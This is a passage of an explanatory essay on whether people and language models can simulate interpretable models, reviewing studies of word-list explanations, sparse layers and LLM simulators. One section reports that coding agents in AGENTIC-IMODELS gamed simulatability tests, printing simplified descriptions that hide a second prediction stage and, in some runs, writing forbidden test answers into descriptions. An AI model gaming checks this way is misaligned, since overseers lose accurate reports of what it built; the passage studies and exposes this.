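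The explanations did help with editing. While participants could see the linear model's coefficients, they flipped 36.7 percent of its labels, compared with 8.2 percent in the control group. Little of this advantage remained on the test reviews, which had no highlights. The model's confidence fell only about three points more there than in the control group. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5 percent level, but the interval in its results, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero. The clearest benefit in the test phase came from the word lists, which more than doubled both the share of BERT's labels that people flipped and the fall in its confidence.

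### Why changing an output is easier than predicting it

The people with word lists were much better at manipulating BERT but no better at predicting it. The arithmetic of a linear model suggests why. To predict the label, a person needs to know whether the contributions of dozens of words add up to more or less than zero, but one coefficient is enough to push the sum in a given direction. Someone who knows that "Chicago" counts towards fake can delete it and be confident that the score will move towards genuine, whatever the other words add up to. BERT is not linear, but the linear imitation matched it often enough for this method to work.

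Wong and colleagues used their sparse layers in a similar way to examine a BERT classifier of toxic comments, which earlier researchers had trained not to treat mentions of religious and other groups as toxic. In the sparse layer, words for such groups counted heavily against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments changed the label to non-toxic 74.4 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 62.2 percent with the original dense one. A developer could find this fault even without being able to predict how the classifier would label any given comment.

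Arora and colleagues recommend that future studies use editing tasks, because these can reveal differences between explanations that simulation scores do not. Editing seems to be the more sensitive test of whether people have learned anything about a model. But it can't replace simulation as a test of Lipton's criterion, since a person can know a few of a model's weaknesses and still be unable to work out its output.

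### Why the two studies differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Wong and colleagues showed people the same kind of excerpt from two different layers. Arora and colleagues compared people who had seen explanations of a classifier with people who hadn't. Neither study found that people could predict a linear model with thousands of weights from a small part of it. People scored 35.61 percent on the dense image layer and 54.5 percent on the text model, both close to what they would get by guessing.

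Vocabulary size could explain much of the difference between the text model and the sparse image layer. Arora and colleagues don't say how many words their model used, but *Detection of Opinion Spam with Character n-grams* (Hernández Fusilier et al., 2015) reports 5,920 single-word features in the favourable reviews from the same collection and 8,131 in the unfavourable ones. Each review uses only about a hundred of these words, but people had to remember the weights from earlier reviews, and many words in the next review would not have appeared in those. In the image study, the five patterns came from a set of about 39, and people had nothing to remember.

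An equally good explanation is what participants could see when they guessed. In the image study, they could see the features and weights. In the text study, they always guessed before seeing the highlights, even during training. This kept the highlights from giving away the answer, but nobody in that study tried to predict the linear model with its coefficients in view. The text study therefore tested whether people can learn a large linear model from examples and then predict its output from memory. Rawshan and colleagues' participants could predict from memory with linear weights, but they had only three or six weights to remember.

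Participants' beliefs about the task also differed. People know what feathers and glass bottles look like and can recognize them in a new photograph without training. Few people would guess that in Ott and colleagues' best classifier, the words that counted most towards fake included "chicago", "my" and "luxury", while "location", "floor" and "bathroom" counted towards genuine. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, showed eight people such words highlighted in the same kind of reviews, and all eight were confused. "I couldn't imagine why those words were highlighted," one said. Some made up their own reasons, which were often wrong. "Chicago" seems to count towards fake because people who write fake reviews tend to give the hotel's full name. In a larger study with 220 people, those who received explanations of such patterns became better at spotting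 fake reviews than those who saw only the words, though that is a different task from predicting the classifier's output.

Unfamiliar cues can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 people predicted how a classifier would label film reviews, where everyone knows which words are favourable. Those who saw explanations from LIME were right 68 percent of the time, those who saw explanations from the network's attention weights 69 percent, and those who saw random highlights 75 percent. With ten people in each group, the differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that real explanations helped. As in the text study, people had difficulty applying what they had learned to new examples.

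Only Wong and colleagues varied the size of the layer while keeping the same type of display, so their study is the better evidence that sparsity itself makes a difference. To separate the effects of size and display in the text study, researchers would have to show people the coefficients while they guess, once with a model that uses the full vocabulary and once with a model that uses only about 20 words.

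## Language models in place of human subjects

Experiments like these can need thousands of participants, and many researchers now give simulation tasks to language models instead.

### Who the reader is and how long it takes

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, made an early case for replacing human subjects with language models, arguing that studies with people are costly, slow and hard to scale. They reran one such study, which compared two kinds of explanation, with seven language models as participants. The language models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some matched them more closely than others.

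Language models also make much larger experiments possible. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations that 18 language models gave for their answers helped to predict their answers to similar questions. Five language models each made predictions for 7,000 pairs of questions for each of the 18 models, once with the explanation and once without. At ten seconds per prediction, people would have needed 3,500 hours to make all 1.26 million.

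Lipton's criterion refers to a person and a reasonable time, and replacing the person with a language model changes both. In the inequality $n \le T/t$, the time per step, $t$, is close to zero for a computer. A language model that can run code could reproduce the output of almost any model whose parameters it has, including a network with a billion weights, so the time limit would exclude very little. Experimenters therefore have to restrict the language model in some other way, for example by giving it only a text description and having it answer without running code. Its score then depends on how well it handles long texts and arithmetic, and that ability has no fixed relation to human memory or patience.

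Developers replace language models every few months, so a simulatability score obtained with one as the subject may not hold for the next. People's working memory, by contrast, is much the same as when Miller wrote about it in 1956.

### A language model reads a regression

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) also used a language model as the reader in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, because they expect AI agents to do more and more data analysis and want statistical models that agents can interpret. They had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a regression model to improve both its accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on a set of simulatability tests. In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the fitted model's printed description and answered questions about the model.

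Their worked example is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients. The data follow $y=3x_0+2x_1$ plus noise, and a third feature, $x_2$, has no effect. The fitted model prints

$$\hat{y}=2.98x_0+1.97x_1+0.03x_2+0.01$$

One question asks for the output when $x_0$ is 2 and the other features are 0. The answer is $2.98\times 2+0.01$, or 5.97. This task is close to Lipton's idea of simulation, with every parameter visible.

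GPT-4o passed three of the four tests in the example. It failed the one that required finding the value of $x_0$ that produces an output of 8.50. The paper gives the answer as 2.18 with the other features at 0, but the printed equation outputs only 6.51 for those values. With $x_1$ at 1 it outputs 8.48, so the intended question probably set $x_1$ to 1. If GPT-4o was given the question with $x_1$ at 0, the grader would have rejected the correct answer, 2.85.

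There are 200 tests in all:

| Type | Typical question | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which feature matters most? | 32 |
| Point simulation | What is the output for this input? | 43 |
| Sensitivity analysis | How does the output change if this feature rises by one? | 32 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | What value of this feature gives this output? | 28 |
| Structural understanding | Can one compute the model in ten operations or fewer? | 28 |
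| Complex function simulation | What is the output when the data follow a curve or a threshold? | 37 |

Only 80 of these tests, the two simulation types, require predicting the output for a given input. The coding agents used 43 of the 200 tests during their search, and Singh and colleagues held back the other 157 to check the results. The table gives scores on those 157 tests. The accuracy rank runs from 0 for the best model to 1 for the worst, and the paper gives a single range for the first two models.

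| Model | Held-out tests passed | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Small tree (eight endpoints) | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables of data | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, designed by a coding agent | 0.71 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o did about equally well with the linear regression and the tree, but Slack and colleagues' participants did clearly better with trees than with logistic regressions. GPT-4o's pass rate also had no consistent relation to the number of features. Across all the models in the search, it passed 90 percent of the time on a simple prediction in the first set of tests, 46 percent with eight features and 24 percent with twelve. On the held-out tests, it passed 29 percent of the time with two to four features and 90 percent with seven to nine. Each held-out group has only three tests, so a few awkward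 questions could explain the reversal, but these scores would still be a poor guide to how many features a person can manage.

### A short description of a long computation

HingeEBM seems almost as accurate as TabPFN and as easy to read as a linear regression. It does this by printing a simpler model than the one it uses to make predictions.

The model has two stages. The first is a lasso regression on hinges, terms such as $\max(0,x-t)$ that stay at zero up to a threshold $t$ and then rise linearly, so a feature's effect can change slope. The second is an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GAM that builds its curves from many small trees. The EBM is trained to correct the first stage's errors, and its corrections are added to the first stage's output. The printed description omits the second stage, gives each feature a single slope instead of its hinges, and is headed "Ridge Regression".

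An example in the paper shows how much this can matter. The data follow $2x_0+0.5x_1+f(x_2)$ plus noise, where $f(x_2)$ is $1.5x_2$ for positive values and $0.3x_2$ otherwise. HingeEBM prints

$$\hat{y}=1.9688x_0+0.5194x_1+1.5351x_2-0.1190$$

With $x_2$ at 1 and the other features at 0, the equation gives 1.42, close to the true value of 1.5. With $x_2$ at −1, it gives −1.65, but the true value is −0.3. Singh and colleagues report that the hidden stage captures the bend, so the model's actual output should be near −0.3. A person who calculated the printed equation correctly would have a simulation error of more than 1.3.

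In eight of the ten evolved models that the paper highlights, the agent optimized the display separately from the predictor. HybridGAM's display omits its random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees. TeacherStudentRuleSpline, which has the highest score of the ten (0.80), uses boosted trees to predict batches of inputs but prints a short formula trained to imitate the trees.

These models fail Lipton's criterion because a reader cannot step through calculations that the description leaves out. They can still pass the tests because much of the test data is linear, so the hidden stage has little to correct, and because the grader accepts answers within a tolerance. For some questions, the grader also bases the correct answer on the function that generated the data, not on the fitted model. HingeEBM gets the same score as another evolved model, a tree with four endpoints that a person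 can work through in two comparisons.

The printed equation is a post-hoc explanation, and may be a useful one. AI agents' data analyses scored 8 to 73 percent higher when the agents had access to the evolved models, although GPT-4o was the judge there too. But a defence attorney who used such an equation to check a client's risk score could calculate correctly and still get a different number from the court's.

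Singh and colleagues found some cheating. Several evolved models, mostly from one run, had the answers to the first set of tests written into their descriptions, which the prompt forbade. The held-out tests exposed them because the memorized answers no longer helped. Hidden stages are harder to catch this way because the new questions are of the same kinds as the old ones. A better check would be to compare the printed equation's outputs with the model's own on thousands of inputs, which requires no reader.

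The scores also depend on which language model takes the tests. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, HingeEBM scored 50 percent, the score of ordinary boosted trees fell from 53 to 15 percent, and TabPFN's fell to about zero. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. The scores from GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.83, so largely the same models were easier for both. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of these scores measure interpretability for people.

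### Solving the task instead of simulating the classifier

GPT-4o could not have learned an invented regression's coefficients in advance. But when the model being simulated classifies real texts, a language model can predict its outputs by classifying the texts itself, which helps to explain how Poché and colleagues' simulators scored above 70 percent on several datasets without explanations or examples.

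They tested four language models on six collections of texts, with three kinds of explanation: concepts, important words and written rationales. Concepts raised the scores of three of the models, usually by one to three percentage points, while most explanations made the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, worse. On average, any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction 77 to 90 percent of the time, even when one contained no explanation.

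The film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were judging the texts themselves. The classifier was right on half of the reviews. Given only the task description and the class names, every simulator matched the true label more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. On the datasets with higher scores, the simulators may have shared the classifier's mistakes because some texts would mislead almost any reader.

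The content of the explanations made little difference. For a classifier that sorts biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The simulators averaged 71.2 percent with either method. Explicitly telling them to reproduce the classifier's output, even when their own answer would differ, generally lowered their scores.

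Poché and colleagues do not conclude that the simulators ignored the explanations, which helped most on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly is harder. The simulators were also fairly small (at most 15 billion parameters) and answered without a reasoning step, so larger ones might behave differently.

*ConSim*, the method they were replicating, has a defence against this shortcut. It replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so a simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test the defence, Poché and colleagues wrote a deliberately empty explanation that gives each class's real name as its concept. For example, it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", which reveals the hidden name but nothing about how the classifier works.

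When the class names were hidden, this explanation beat every real method. Its average lead was 2.2 percentage points over the best of them and 13.8 over no explanation. When the names were visible, its lead over no explanation was only 0.2 points. Removing class names from the explanations would not fix this, because a word like "teeth" also reveals the class. A method can therefore rank highly under *ConSim* partly because its concepts are good clues to the names.

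They recommend five controls:

- Include more of the classifier's errors, where its behaviour differs from the true answer.
- Add an explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real methods beat it.
- Use several language models, preferably capable ones, and report each one's results.
- Repeat the test on enough random samples, and report the size of effects as well as their significance.
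- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

Another control is to swap in an explanation from a different source. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy with or without the explanation. A rise from 80 to 84 percent, for example, is a gain of 20 percent. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. Mayne and colleagues then replaced some of these explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 family, and by less for the other four families. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But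 any good justification of the same answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so a high gain is weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model that gave it.

### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same simulation task, which was to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants then predicted whether it would say they could if someone modified them to the size, shape and weight of pins. They made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

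The 28 volunteers, all university students, were right 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1 served as judges. Over all the explanations in the study, which also included some from two other models, accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1.

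These gains are not comparable with the human gain. People had to choose yes or no, while the judges could say that they couldn't guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Explanations made the judges guess more often, and that alone raised their scores. On the questions the judges did answer, explanations of GPT-4 improved their accuracy by an average of two to three points, about as much as they helped people. This comparison is not exact either, because the judges answered more questions when they had explanations.

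The judges' predictions often differed from people's on the same questions. The paper reports agreement of 60.1 percent without explanations and 59.1 percent with them, which are the averages for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, the figures average about 57 percent in both cases.

Some agreement is inevitable when both sides are often right. With explanations, people were right 63.4 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo was right on about 86 percent of the questions about GPT-4 that it answered. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on

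$$0.634\times0.86+0.366\times0.14\approx 0.60$$

of the questions. That is almost exactly the reported figure. The calculation is rough, because the judge's accuracy comes from a larger set of questions, but it gives no sign that the judge found the same questions hard as people did.

The averages also hide large shifts. When GPT-4.1 saw the explanations, its agreement with people fell from 66 to 48 percent on questions that added background facts, and rose from 34 to 60 percent on questions that reversed an assumption. Each figure is based on only about 50 questions. Both judges were old models by the end of 2026, and newer ones might match people better or differ from them in other ways.

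### When a ranking carries over to people

A language model could predict people's individual answers badly and still correctly show which of two explanations helps people more. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can agree on which of two rooms is warmer. The ranking is guaranteed to be correct if the language model's errors for the two explanations differ by less than the true gap between them.

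One of the human studies is close to a simulation task. Participants learned about blood alcohol from examples and then predicted a formula's results for new cases. They were right 63.6 percent of the time after one kind of explanation, 61.4 percent after another and 59.0 percent after no explanation. A language model that was 20 points more accurate than the participants with the first kind and 21 points more accurate with the second would still rank the two kinds correctly. If it were 23 points more accurate with the second, it would reverse the ranking.

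Kenny and colleagues ran adapted versions of five such studies on 14 language models. The average correlation between the models' rankings and the human ones was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On a version of the blood-alcohol task with invented data, eight of the 14 models ranked the three conditions in the same order as people did. A random order would match one time in six, so this is better than chance, though ranking only three conditions is an easy test. The models' rankings were less reliable when the differences between people's results were small. The researchers also left a text classification task out of their main results, because the models did so well without explanations that adding them could make little difference.

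*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some language models reproduced the direction of the effects seen in human behavioural experiments, but others exaggerated or distorted their size.

This makes language models useful for choosing which explanations or displays to test on people, especially when the alternatives are very different. If several capable language models can't work out an output from a description, the description may well lack something a person would need too. Their success is weaker evidence about people, because a language model may manage arithmetic that most people would get wrong or never attempt, as probably happened with many participants who saw the apartment model's eight coefficients. A language model's score also can't show how long a person would need.
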